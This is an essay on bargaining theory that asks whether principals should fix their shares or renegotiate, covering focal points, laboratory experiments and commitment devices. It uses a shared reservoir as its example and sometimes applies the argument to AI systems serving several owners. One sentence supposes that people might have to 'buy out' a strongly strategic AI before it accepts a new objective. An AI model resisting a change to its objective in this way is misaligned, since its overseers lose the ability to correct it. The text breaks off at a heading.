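# Fixed shares as focal points and commitments against perpetual rebargaining

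## What it means to fix shares

Parties who control something together, such as a river, a company or an AI system, have to settle how large a share each of them gets and how long that division holds. They can fix the shares, so that each party keeps the same share even if its strength later changes, or they can bargain again when circumstances change. Treaties, constitutions and partnership contracts all involve a choice of this kind, as does the design of an AI system that serves more than one owner.

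Suppose two states, A and B, own a reservoir that yields 100 units of water a year. They agree that A takes 60 and B takes 40. Ten years later, A is richer and better armed, and it asks for 70, although the reservoir has not changed. B can point to the agreement and refuse, or it can bargain. Should the two states have made an agreement at the outset that would prevent such a request from succeeding?

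A and B are the *principals*, the people, groups or states on whose behalf a shared agent or institution acts. A principal's *share* is the fraction it receives of a good, of votes, or of an agent's concern. *Rebargaining* means reopening an agreed division to demand a different one.

### Where 60:40 comes from

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo 2000) defines a bargaining situation as one in which the players have a common interest in cooperating but opposed interests over how to do it. Both states want the dam to run, and each wants more of the water. A state's *disagreement outcome* is what it gets if no agreement holds. Suppose A could draw 30 units from its own wells and B could draw 10. The reservoir's 100 units are 60 more than the 40 they could draw from their wells, and this gain from cooperating is the *surplus*. If the states split the surplus equally,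 A gets 30 + 30 = 60 and B gets 10 + 30 = 40.

In general, if each state values every unit of water equally, A receives

d_A + h(V − d_A − d_B),

where V is the total, d_A and d_B are the two disagreement outcomes, and h is the fraction of the surplus that goes to A. That fraction measures A's *bargaining power*. Patience is one source of it. Muthoo's example is a house that the owner would sell for £50,000 or more and a buyer would take for £70,000 or less. If both are equally impatient they probably settle at £60,000, but a buyer desperate for somewhere to live may pay £69,000. A party that fears a breakdown of the talks less than the other does, or that has made it costly for itself to back down, also tends to get more.

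A's later claim to 70 units could have several origins, and the formula gives the same answer for each of these:

| Situation | A's disagreement outcome | B's disagreement outcome | A's part of the surplus | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 30 | 10 | 1/2 | 60:40 |
| A digs better wells | 50 | 10 | 1/2 | 70:30 |
| A can now wreck B's wells and canals | 30 | −10 | 1/2 | 70:30 |
| A can now wait longer than B | 30 | 10 | 2/3 | 70:30 |

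The row about wrecked wells is the uncomfortable one, because when threats affect a bargain, a party can improve its terms by becoming more dangerous as well as by becoming more useful. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining to cases where threats play a role. In a later model that the economist József Sákovics co-wrote, the expected result of open conflict determines the whole agreement.

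Bargaining therefore gives a weak party only limited protection. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes a party's disagreement outcome from what it would have if the other party did not exist, and points out that bargaining secures only the disagreement outcome. If A could do enough damage to push B's disagreement outcome down to −60, the formula would leave B with 5 units. That is half of what B could draw from its wells if it had never met A, but B would still be right to accept.

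Greater strength does not always support a greater claim, however. Suppose A can use its better wells only by leaving the reservoir agreement for good. The wells would give it 50 units, but it already gets 60, so B can ignore its threat to leave. Muthoo calls this the outside option principle: an alternative outside the agreement improves a party's terms only if it is worth more than what the party would otherwise get. But if A can use the wells while the two sides negotiate, or if the talks might collapse by accident, even 50 units make A less eager to settle and so raise its share. An agreement at 60:40 might therefore survive a large shift in power or come under pressure from a small one, depending on what A's new strength allows it to do.

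A division is *Pareto optimal* if no other makes one party better off without making another worse off. An agreement that gave A 55 units and B 35 and let 10 run into the sea would fail this test, but 60:40 passes, and so do 70:30 and 99:1. Pareto optimality rules out waste but doesn't determine who should get what. Since 60:40 already wastes nothing, A's request is a pure transfer of ten units from B to A, and whatever the two states spend arguing about it is a loss to the pair.

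### Slices and weights

A share of votes works differently from a share of a good, such as 60 units of water. If A has 60 per cent of the votes on a board that runs the dam, B has 40 per cent, and a simple majority decides, A wins every vote on which they disagree.

A share can also be a weight. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them and who bargain over "how much" it will prioritise each. (If they cannot agree, Critch expects them to fall back on separate machines that compete, which is their disagreement outcome.) The obvious way to express the result is an objective of the form

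w1·U1 + w2·U2,

where U1 and U2 are numbers that measure how good an outcome is for each principal, and w1 and w2 are the weights. The machine takes whichever action gives the highest total. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports this form for principals who hold the same beliefs. Methods of this family are already in use in research on language models: *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes work that combines the utilities of groups with conflicting values through welfare or bargaining objectives.

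A principal with a weight of 0.6 does not necessarily receive 60 per cent of the goods. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the example of a robot that must give a cake to one of two principals or cut it in half. Each principal values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole at 30. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, giving everything to A scores 0.6 × 30 = 18, giving everything to B scores 12, and cutting the cake scores 12 + 8 = 20. The robot therefore cuts the cake, and the principals get equal halves despite their unequal weights. If the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3, cutting still scores 20, but giving everything to A scores 21, so B gets nothing. The outcome switches when A's weight passes two thirds, so a principal who agrees to a small change in weights may be agreeing to a large change in how much cake they get.

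The effect of the weights also depends on the units. Multiplying all of B's numbers by ten leaves B's preferences unchanged, but with the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the robot now gives B the whole cake. Principals who want to fix their weights therefore have to fix the scales too, and a dispute about the scales is in effect a dispute about shares.

In return, weights offer flexibility. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two equally strong movements competing to control the future. Ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals. Each side rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so an even contest is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care most about diversity and about large, majestic animals, and the welfarists could do most of what they want among the animals the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik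 guesses that such a deal might be worth 60 to each side. A machine that gave the two sides equal weight would choose this deal, because 60 for each adds up to more than 100 for one and 0 for the other, but simply dividing the land might not achieve it.

Principals who hold slices can reach similar gains by trading. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, has Alice and Bob divide a pile of tokens that she can exchange only for pennies and he can exchange for millions of dollars. Equal slices waste almost half of the possible value, because Alice turns her half of the tokens into pennies. Both do better if Bob takes every token and pays Alice out of the proceeds. The essay suggests that principals could also use weights in a joint objective as a means of payment. Fixing each principal's entitlement therefore need not determine who ends up using the resource. B can keep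 its right to 40 units and sell ten of them to A each year at a price it likes.

### Three regimes

A and B have roughly three ways to treat their 60:40 split over time.

Under *fixed shares*, A has 60 and B has 40 for good. Changes in their power, numbers or contributions make no difference.

Under *rule-governed shares*, the split can change only by a rule that A and B agreed on in advance. They might tie each side's share of the water to its population and recalculate after every census. A's army then has no effect on the split unless the rule includes armies as a factor.

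Under *open shares*, either party can demand a new division at any time, and the existing division has no special standing if the talks fail.

The last clause matters most. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws on the economics of contracts for the point that a first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over its replacement. If 60:40 stays in force until both states consent to something else, A still gets 60 percent when talks fail, and to get more it has to offer B something B values more than the water B would give up. If 60:40 lapses as soon as A objects, A's bargaining position depends on its wells and its army. Identical talks may therefore reach very different results in the two cases.

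The same paper also shows the appeal of reopening terms, which is that people who write them later know more than those who wrote them early. If B's farmers turn out to need water in spring and A's in autumn, a new timetable could help both, and a regime that forbade every change would block it. Such a change creates value and gives both sides a reason to agree, whereas A's demand for 70 only moves water from one side to the other. The case for fixed shares is a case against reopenings that only move water. It is harder to make if the parties cannot tell the two kinds of reopening apart, or if a party can present one as the other.

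Power shapes the original split under all three regimes. Tomasik argues that compromises are necessarily weighted by power, however people feel about equal say, and the 60:40 split reflected the wells that A and B had when they signed. Fixed shares preserve that balance of power, open shares change with it, and rule-governed shares follow whatever the rule measures. A state that expects to decline would therefore prefer to fix its share now, while one that expects to grow would rather wait or ask for more than its present strength justifies, as founders may refuse an early offer for a company they expect to be worth more. By the same reasoning, Tomasik argues that the movement against wild-animal suffering should not settle early for too little, because it is small but could grow.

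The choice of whether to fix shares matters more when an AI's objective is set once. People run ordinary institutions and can stop cooperating with a division they no longer accept, but a capable AI could go on applying 60:40 after both principals had changed their minds. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* raises the possibility that people might have to "buy out" a strongly strategic system to make it accept a new objective. This persistence would make a promise to keep the shares easier to believe, but it would also make a mistake in them harder to correct.

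### The argument for fixing

The case for fixed shares over open shares has four premises.

1. Among the divisions that the parties could all accept, one stands out, so that each party expects the others to expect it.
2. Each party can believe the others' promise to keep to that division, even when one of them later becomes strong enough to demand more.
3. Reopening the division is costly, and the parties pay the cost each time.
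4. The growing gap between fixed shares and real power, or *drift*, does less harm than reopening would.

Therefore the parties do better to fix their shares than to leave them open.

Premises 1 and 2 are about whether A and B can fix their shares. If no division stands out, they may never settle on one, and if nobody believes the promise to keep to it, the shares are still open to bargaining in practice. Premises 3 and 4 are about whether fixing the shares is worth it. Premise 3 alone doesn't establish that, since even burdensome bargaining can be better than living for a century with a division that one side resents.

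As A grows stronger, premises 2 and 4 both become harder to sustain. The gap between A's share and its strength widens, so A would gain more by breaking its word. Mohseni takes the general problem from the theory of war. A rising party cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms once it is stronger, and the declining party, which can see this, may prefer to act while it still can. Mohseni adds that the parties must also bargain over any device to bind the stronger one, and its terms will depend on the power they have at the time, so B would do better to ask for guarantees in the first year than in the tenth.

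Premise 3 looks like the safest of the four. Muthoo observes that if the parties lost nothing by haggling, neither would have a reason to concede and the talks could go on indefinitely, so bargaining ends partly because they lose something by continuing. But premise 3 is in some tension with premise 1. If 60:40 stood out so clearly that everyone expected any new talks to return to it, A would have little reason to ask for 70, and the talks would be short and take little from either side. The parties stand to lose much from reopening talks mainly where several divisions look plausible, and in those cases it is least clear which one to fix.

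The argument so far also gives no reason to reject rule-governed shares. A census rule would spare A and B most of the haggling while letting the split follow at least one real change, so it might keep the benefit in premise 3 and reduce the harm in premise 4. To prefer fixed shares even to a good rule, one has to think that A and B would fight over the rule itself, including who counts the population, whether migrants are included, and whether population is the right measure.

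## Focal points and why one division stands out

The case for fixed shares starts from the premise that one division stands out among all those A and B could both accept. Game theory alone doesn't single one out.

### The demand game

Suppose A and B cannot talk to each other. Each writes down how many of the reservoir's 100 units it claims. If the two claims add up to 100 or less, each state gets what it claimed. If they add up to more, neither gets anything. Economists call this the *demand game*.

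A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its choice. Claims of 60 and 40 are an equilibrium because, if A expects B to claim 40, claiming 61 gets A nothing and claiming 59 wastes a unit. For the same reason, 50:50, 99:1 and every other pair of claims that adds up to 100 are also equilibria. Even both states claiming all 100 units and getting nothing is an equilibrium, since neither could gain by lowering only its claim.

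The wells narrow the range a little. If A can fall back on 30 units and B on 10, neither will accept less, so A could still get anywhere from 30 to 90. Splitting the 60-unit surplus equally would give A 60 units and B 40, but the rules of the game don't make A and B split it equally or expect each other to.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why theorists could not solve this problem by reasoning alone. If everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to act differently, and the prediction would fail. A game with one equilibrium therefore has one rational prediction, but in a game with many, this argument cannot choose among them. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten spent years looking for a rule that would select a single equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. The reply was that any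 such rule would work once the players generally accepted it, but so would a different rule. Likewise, the formula that yields 60:40 can settle the division between two states that both have it in mind, but so could another formula.

Myerson also shows what players lose when they have no common expectation. Two people stand near an object worth 9 to either of them, and each decides whether to claim it. A lone claimant gets the 9, but if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. In two of the equilibria, one person claims the object and the other leaves it alone. In a third, neither knows whose it is, and each claims it with a probability of 90 per cent. They then fight 81 per cent of the time, and each has an expected gain of 0. If they share an idea of who owns the object, the owner gains 9 and the other person gets 0, which is no worse than in the third equilibrium.

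### Schelling's answer

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a solution in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (Schelling 1957), an article that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), which first appeared in 1960. People in such games look for an outcome that each expects the other to expect. He called it a *focal point*. When Schelling put the demand game to 40 people with $100 at stake, 36 of them claimed $50. (Two of the others claimed $49 and $49.99.)

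His samples were small, and he described them as unscientific. An equal split is also the easiest case, because it favours nobody. His other puzzles are better evidence, because their obvious answers left one side worse off. In one, players A, B and C each had to write the three letters in some order. If all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first won $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Of the 16 people who played C, 14 wrote ABC, putting themselves last. A C who held out for first place would have matched nobody.

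In another puzzle, two commanders each had to draw a line on a map for their troops to occupy, and they would fight if the lines overlapped or left a gap. Fourteen people on each side drew the line exactly along the river, regardless of which side that favoured. The 15 people who did not follow the river drew 14 different lines.

Focal points appear to matter even when negotiators can talk. Schelling observed that long negotiations over complicated formulas tend to end in crude divisions, such as equal shares, shares proportional to some common magnitude like population or national product, or the shares from an earlier negotiation that has no logical bearing on the present one. States considered many formulas for their contributions to the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s and ended with a flat 1 per cent of national product. A few years after the Second World War, a number of oil-royalty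 agreements in the Middle East quickly settled at 50:50.

### Where a retreat can stop

A conspicuous number can matter in a bargain even though both sides are free to argue for any other. Schelling's explanation begins with the fact that in most bargains each side would concede more rather than lose the deal, and the other side often knows it. B would take 39 units, or 35, rather than fall back on the 10 units from its wells, so it cannot defend its 40 by insisting that it would accept nothing less. B needs some reason for A to expect B to stop at 40, and A's expectation depends in turn on what A thinks B expects.

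Schelling gives the example of a negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent. The negotiator can retreat to 50 and stop there, but after a retreat to 49 the other side will expect more, because whatever made 50 impossible to hold will presumably make 49 impossible to hold too. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, an online essay, adds that someone who asks for 52.3 per cent has to explain why it should not be 51 or 55. The only defence of a focal point may be the question "If not here, where?", but other points on the scale lack even that defence.

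The argument gives B a reason to refuse even a very small change to an agreement already in force. Suppose A has 60 and B has 40, and A asks for 61. One unit hardly matters to B, but once B has accepted 39, it has no better reason to refuse 38. B therefore has to count everything it would expect to lose after conceding, as well as the one unit. A can work this out too, so if pressing a demand has any downside for A, it gains nothing by pressing one it expects B to refuse.

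The argument is weaker when there is another conspicuous stopping point nearby. Schelling notes that in the Korean War the thirty-eighth parallel was a powerful focus for a stalemate, but so was the "waist" of the peninsula, and an army could move to the waist without signalling that it meant to go further. If A asks for two thirds of the water, B can likewise concede without signalling that it would concede more. The argument therefore supports the claim that shares move rarely and in jumps between conspicuous divisions, but not that they never move. It also leaves open whether A would keep its word if it could gain by breaking it, which Schelling treats separately as a problem of binding oneself.

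### Fair, halfway and existing divisions

A focal point is the division that each party expects the other to expect, although people often use the term loosely for any division that seems reasonable. Suppose A and B's farmers need water in the proportion 45:55, and both governments think need is the fair standard. A opens the talks by demanding 80 percent of the water and B offers it 50, so the midpoint is 65:35. Gauges show that A has recently been drawing 63 percent, while the treaty gives it 60. The focal point is probably the treaty's 60:40 division, even though it differs from the division both governments consider fair, the midpoint of their opening positions, and A's recent use.

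A fair division depends on what each party deserves or needs, and two parties can agree on the standard without agreeing on the number. One engineer may estimate B's need at 54 units and another at 57. A division also doesn't have to be fair to be a focal point. Schelling notes that splitting the difference in an argument over a ransom is not particularly fair, though it has the same arithmetical neatness as dividing $100 in half. But he allows that a division everyone recognises as fair attracts attention for that reason, which adds to its moral force. Myerson argues that even players who care nothing for justice may follow a shared idea of it, because a player who claims more than its due will clash with another who expects its own due.

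A compromise depends on the opening demands. If A had opened at 90 instead of 80, the halfway point would have moved from 65 to 70. Offers to split the difference end many negotiations, so the halfway point can be focal in a single negotiation. But it is a poor basis for shares that have to last, because a party can open a new round with a more extreme demand. Sometimes no compromise stands out. Schelling observes that the armies of the Second World War refrained from using poison gas, mostly without any formal agreement. "No gas" was a simple rule, whereas a limit on how much gas to use, or against whom, would have competed with many other possible limits.

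The status quo, meaning whatever division is in operation, is often conspicuous. In one of Schelling's games, one player held a sheet marked with an X and the other a blank sheet, and each could change their own sheet. They won only if exactly one X remained, with $3 for whoever held it and $2 for the other. Most players in both roles left their sheets alone. But the 63 units on A's gauge are a status quo that nobody chose and few people have noticed, and if the figure crept up to 64, B could not point to a moment when A had crossed a line. A focal point can also be a past state of affairs, such as an old boundary to which two armies return.

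### Experiments with conflicting interests

Schelling's informal results hold up well when the players want the same thing. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) surveys later experiments and finds much more mixed results when the players' interests conflict, as they always do over shares.

The most discouraging result comes from *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008). Pairs of players, without communicating, chose between two options labelled X and Y and won money only if they chose the same one. When each player would get $5 either way, 76 per cent chose X, enough for two randomly chosen players to match 64 per cent of the time. In another version, a match paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, and each option favoured a different player. This ten-cent difference was enough to make players stop relying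 on the label. Only 52 per cent chose X, and the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, lower than if each had tossed a coin. With $6 or $10 in place of $5.10, the rate was 46 or 47 per cent.

Isoni and colleagues' survey describes a 2015 replication with stakes either a tenth or three times the size of the original's. Higher stakes led more people to choose the conspicuous label when interests coincided, but not when they conflicted.

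X and Y are weak labels, though, and choosing between them is not much like dividing a reservoir. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) uses a game that looks more like bargaining. Two players have bases on opposite sides of a grid, and discs worth money lie between them. Each player secretly claims discs, and if both claim the same disc, neither gets anything. A disc's position doesn't affect its value, but it suggests the obvious rule that each player takes the discs on their own side. The table shows how much of the available money players could expect to collect in two-disc games, first when each disc lay near one player and then when position favoured neither.

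| Values of the two discs | Expected share of the money, one disc near each player | Expected share of the money, discs in neutral positions |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of interest | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Position helped the players a good deal when the discs were worth 6 and 5. The player nearer the less valuable disc claimed it about as often as the other player claimed the more valuable one. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, the benefit almost vanished. A focal point can therefore lead people to accept a slightly smaller share, but these players were much less willing to accept a tiny one just because it lay on their side of the table.

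The difficulty comes mainly from the conflict of interest, and less from inequality itself. Isoni and colleagues' survey describes a game in which a couple must meet at one of two pizza restaurants, and she will enjoy the evening more than he will at either one. Players in this position coordinated better than players who each preferred a different outcome, even when one stood to get 17 and the other 4. Hiding players' payoffs from each other does not help much. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) found that players who knew only their own payoffs still let those payoffs influence them, and that the cues had little effect on coordination.

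A and B can talk, so the experiment closest to their situation is in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014). It used the same table, but 312 students bargained openly for up to 90 seconds a game and could see each other's claims and change their own. Schelling had argued that focal points should still matter when players can talk, if there is a deadline. In the last instant neither side has time to answer the other, so they are in effect playing a game without communication. If both know how that final game would end, neither will accept anything worse beforehand.

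Many pairs settled in the last few seconds, but position mattered less than Schelling's argument suggests. With two £5 discs, nearly every pair took one each, most within ten seconds. With discs of £6 and £5, 100 of 156 pairs gave each player the nearer disc and 51 did the opposite. With £8 and £3 discs, 64 pairs followed position, 52 went against it, and 37 ended with nothing. In three games, dividing the discs by position would have produced a 7:3 or 8:3 split when a much more even one was available, and none of 72 pairs agreed to divide them that way. Position did have some influence where the money could not be divided evenly. In one such game, the favoured player earned 10 per cent more than the other across 72 matches, according to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017).

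The students' first concern was to waste nothing, and their second was to keep the shares as equal as possible. Given three discs of £5, roughly one pair in ten left a disc on the table to make the payoffs equal, while more than three quarters took all the money and divided it 10:5. Water can be divided evenly without waste, so people like these would probably have split the reservoir 50:50. The experiment therefore strongly supports the idea that equal shares stand out. It gives much less support to the idea that any conspicuous detail can make a division stand out, and it cannot show how 60:40 would fare, because neither player had better wells.

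*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden 2025) uses a newer version of the table to test how far players hold back when claiming everything is safe. In it, 100 people played 24 games without communicating, and each kept every disc that they alone had claimed. A clash over one disc no longer meant losing the others, so claiming everything could never earn less than claiming a part. Even so, between 35 and 63 per cent of players claimed everything, depending on the game, and more than half did so in only four games. Most of the others claimed one side of the most even split that left no discs over, and they favoured the discs nearer to them. Some players seemed to turn down an advantage that the layout gave them. The paper attributes the restraint to *team reasoning*, in which a player asks what the pair ought to do and then does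 their part. *Bargaining over communal endowments after prior interaction* (2025) adds that people who have already dealt with each other are more likely to reason this way, which is mildly encouraging for two states that have run a dam together for years.

Which division stands out also depends on the players. Isoni and colleagues' survey describes an experiment in which American and Indian players could coordinate on an equal split or either of two unequal ones. When the experimenters highlighted an unequal split, the Indian players were more likely to follow the hint, while the Americans responded more strongly when the equal split was highlighted.

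AI systems may settle on different focal points than people do. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models the coordination questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. More reasoning did not help. One model wrote longer and longer justifications and then often picked the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above. So if A and B let AI systems negotiate for them, the systems might converge on a division that neither government would find obvious, or miss one that both take for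 granted.

### Crop shares and borders

Laboratory games last a minute or two, and the players have no neighbours to copy. Peyton Young and Mary Burke (2001), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied contracts under which Illinois farmers pay for the use of land with a fraction of the crop. Nearly all the contracts gave the tenant a half, three fifths or two thirds, though any fraction was possible in principle. Half was the usual share in the north of the state and two thirds in the south. Within each region, the shares mostly did not vary with soil quality, as one would have expected, even though it differed considerably from farm to farm. A tenant on rich land could therefore earn more than a neighbour for similar work.

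The convenience of simple contracts could explain why shares are round fractions, but local custom explains why a half is normal in one region and two thirds in another. These customs partly reflect economics, since the north has better soil on average and landlords there take more of the crop. Custom seems to keep shares from varying with small differences between farms while still allowing large differences between regions, much as one would expect if shares can only move from one focal point to another.

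Borders offer evidence over longer periods. In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, David Carter and Hein Goemans (2011) found that international borders created in the twentieth century had fewer territorial disputes afterwards if they followed earlier administrative lines, such as the edge of a province. An old provincial line may have little to do with which side is stronger or where different peoples live, so prominence itself seems to prevent disputes. But the evidence is observational, and there are other possible explanations. States may have adopted the old line more readily where they had less to fight over, and an old line comes with roads, courts and land records that make it hard to move.

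### When no single division stands out

The premise is harder to defend when several divisions are conspicuous. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to agree, without communicating, on how to share a tax of $25. The puzzle has the same structure as the demand game, but most players divided the tax 10:15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most players in both roles chose an equal split. The extra details suggested so many possible standards that none stood out, so players fell back on equality.

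A British experiment from 1992, which Isoni and colleagues' survey also covers, tested what happens when two standards for dividing money compete. Players held cards from a pack of four aces and four twos, and a pair could share £10 by pooling all four aces. When each held two aces, 95 per cent claimed £5. When one player held three aces and the other one, a split in proportion to aces would give them £7.50 and £2.50, while an equal split would still give £5 each. About half the players on each side claimed £5. Among those with one ace, 33 per cent claimed £2.50. Among those with three, 12 per cent claimed £7.50 and 24 per cent claimed £6, a round number between the two standards. If such players are paired at random, in at least 17 per cent of pairs one claims £5 and the other £6 or more, so their claims exceed £10 and they get nothing. In another 17 per cent, one claims £2.50 and the other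 £5, which leaves a quarter of the money unclaimed.

Information about the parties can create a competing focal point. In experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues, two players divided 100 chances of winning a prize, and each played for a prize of a different value. Players who knew only their own prize tended to split the chances 50:50. If both knew that one prize was worth $20 and the other $5, they could instead equalise their expected winnings by giving 20 chances to the first player and 80 to the second. Agreements moved towards that kind of split, provided the player with the smaller prize knew both values. Principals who fix weights in a joint objective face the same ambiguity, because equal weights may not give them equal expected benefits.

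Rival landmarks also give the parties something new to fight over. Schelling thought that much of the skill in bargaining lies in making one's preferred outcome look obvious before the talks begin, for example by deciding whether a committee will call its costs "dues" or "taxes", or which statistics it will have in front of it. A party that fails at this can confuse the issue by introducing more definitions and data. *anchoring for coordination*, an online post, points out that because people are tempted to plant anchors, everyone has a reason to resist them, although people who ignored all anchors would miss many useful agreements. For A and B, a dispute over whether equality, population or the treaty is the natural basis could be nearly as damaging as an open dispute over the water.

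Unequal parties raise a different difficulty, because the inequality itself can stand out. Isoni and colleagues' survey describes a 1993 experiment in which two players had to coordinate on one of two outcomes, each worth 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. When nothing distinguished the players, they reached the first player's preferred outcome only 19 per cent of the time. The experimenters then let that player leave the game, which would give both players 100 points. By the outside option principle, this should have made no difference, because even the worse agreement gave a player 200 points. Yet the players now reached the first player's preferred outcome 63 per cent of the time. They did so 62 per cent of the time when the first player merely moved first, without the other seeing the choice, and 96 per cent of the time when the first player could send a message.

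The worthless option seems to have made one player the obvious one to favour. A's better wells could have a similar effect even if they were never worth using, because everyone talks about them. Prominence may therefore protect a weak party that can cite an existing treaty, but hurt one negotiating its first agreement with a more visible neighbour.

The remaining hard case is a share whose original reason no longer holds. Suppose A and B chose 60:40 because their populations stood in that ratio, and the populations are now equal. The share no longer matches anything a newcomer could observe. It may still be focal, since Schelling saw negotiations end at shares from earlier agreements, among other outcomes, and thought old boundaries attract agreement whatever their present relevance. But 50:50 is now a stronger alternative than when the states signed, because it is both the equal split and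 the one that matches their populations.

How long the 60:40 split lasts probably depends on how often people use it. If engineers set the sluices by it every spring and both governments print it in their budgets, each side will keep expecting the other to expect it. It offers B little protection if it survives only in an archive. Anyone can work out equal shares without remembering an earlier division, which is part of the appeal of proposals to give every living person equal weight in an AI's objective. But equal shares still require agreement about who counts as a party. If B broke up into two states, each could claim a third of the water, while A could reply that half of it had always been A's.

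## Commitment and what makes a promise not to reopen believable

Even a division that stands out to both states may not last. If A signs at 60:40 and promises never to ask for more, B has to judge whether A will keep that promise ten years later, when A might gain by asking. B has good reason to believe A only if A would gain nothing by breaking its word, or if A has made a *commitment*, an arrangement that penalizes a party for acting otherwise later or prevents it from doing so.

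### Committing to a demand and committing to a division

A bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows this, she will not believe that $16,000 is his limit. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so a seller who knows about the bet must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

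Real negotiators rarely place bets, but they bind themselves in similar ways. Union leaders may encourage their members to demand a particular wage before talks begin, so that management can see the leaders would lose their posts if they settled for less. A government may negotiate under a law that limits what it can concede, when its legislature will not meet again in time to change that law. These tactics work only if the other side knows about them.

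Both sides can bind themselves to a demand, and their demands may conflict. Schelling imagined people who treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding and who bargain by letter. If each signs a final demand before the other's letter arrives, the demands may be incompatible, and both lose a deal they wanted. If A has bound itself to take no less than 70 units and B no less than 40, the two states reach no deal and both draw from their wells. Dutta (2023) models this idea in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, where a player who backs down incurs a penalty that rises with the amount conceded. In some of the model's equilibria, both players stick to incompatible demands through rounds of delay.

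A joint commitment to a division avoids this danger. A binds itself to ask for no more than 60 and B binds itself to ask for no more than 40, so their claims are compatible. Schelling treats this as a promise. The buyer's bet is useful to him only if the seller cannot release him from it, whereas A makes its promise to B, who can release A at any time. Schelling compares the power to make promises to a corporation's "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court. A may likewise gain by letting B enforce A's promise.

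### Why a sincere promise can fail

A may fully intend to keep its promise when it makes it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott 1977) explains why that intention is not enough to make the promise believable. A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is best when made but the planner will later have reason to abandon it, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will build no levees there. Once people have built houses there, the government's best policy is to build levees to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses despite the announcement.

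The same thing can happen at the reservoir. Suppose B could borrow money for works that would raise the yield from 100 units to 120, and repaying the debt would cost B the equivalent of 6 units a year.

| | A receives | B receives | B after repaying the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| B does not build | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| B builds and A keeps to 60:40 | 72 | 48 | 42 |
| B builds and A then takes 16 of the 20 new units | 76 | 44 | 38 |

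Both states prefer the second row to the first. But once B has borrowed the money, A does better in the third row, and B still has to repay the debt. If B expects A to take the extra water, B will not build, and A will get 60 units instead of 72 because it could not commit to leaving that water alone.

Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem can arise even if the planner is neither stupid nor evil. When A decides how much of the new water to take, B has already invested, so A treats the investment as given and ignores how B's expectations about this decision affected whether B invested. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on greed or conflicting goals.

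Kydland and Prescott conclude that workers who control a government might choose a constitution that denies them the power to seize capitalists' wealth, because people save more when they don't fear expropriation, and their savings raise wages. A stronger party can therefore have its own reason to want fixed shares. But this reason applies only if the weaker party has something to invest. If B could do nothing to increase the supply of water, A would lose much less by remaining free to change the shares.

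### Outside enforcement

Two companies can bind themselves by signing a contract that courts will enforce. States seldom have a court that can force them to obey, but A and B might ask a stronger neighbour, C, to punish whichever of them breaks the agreement. Schelling noticed that such arrangements have a weakness, because they move the bargaining to the third party. The seller of the house could offer the person who took the buyer's bet a modest sum to cancel it. In the same way, A could pay C not to punish it. Schelling suggests making bets with many people, so that bringing them all into the talks would cost too much, or using an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

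Myerson makes the more general objection that relying on the state leaves open why its officials would punish people who break contracts and leave everyone else alone. Outside enforcement therefore replaces doubts about A with doubts about C. (An AI enforcer that nobody could bribe might remove some of these doubts, at the price of new ones.)

Sometimes the parties can do without an enforcer by changing the physical situation. In Schelling's example, two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless to be believed. A and B could build a concrete weir that divides the flow 60:40, with no adjustable gates. A would then have to demolish the weir to take more water. But the weir would also rule out a seasonal timetable that both states wanted.

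### High amendment thresholds

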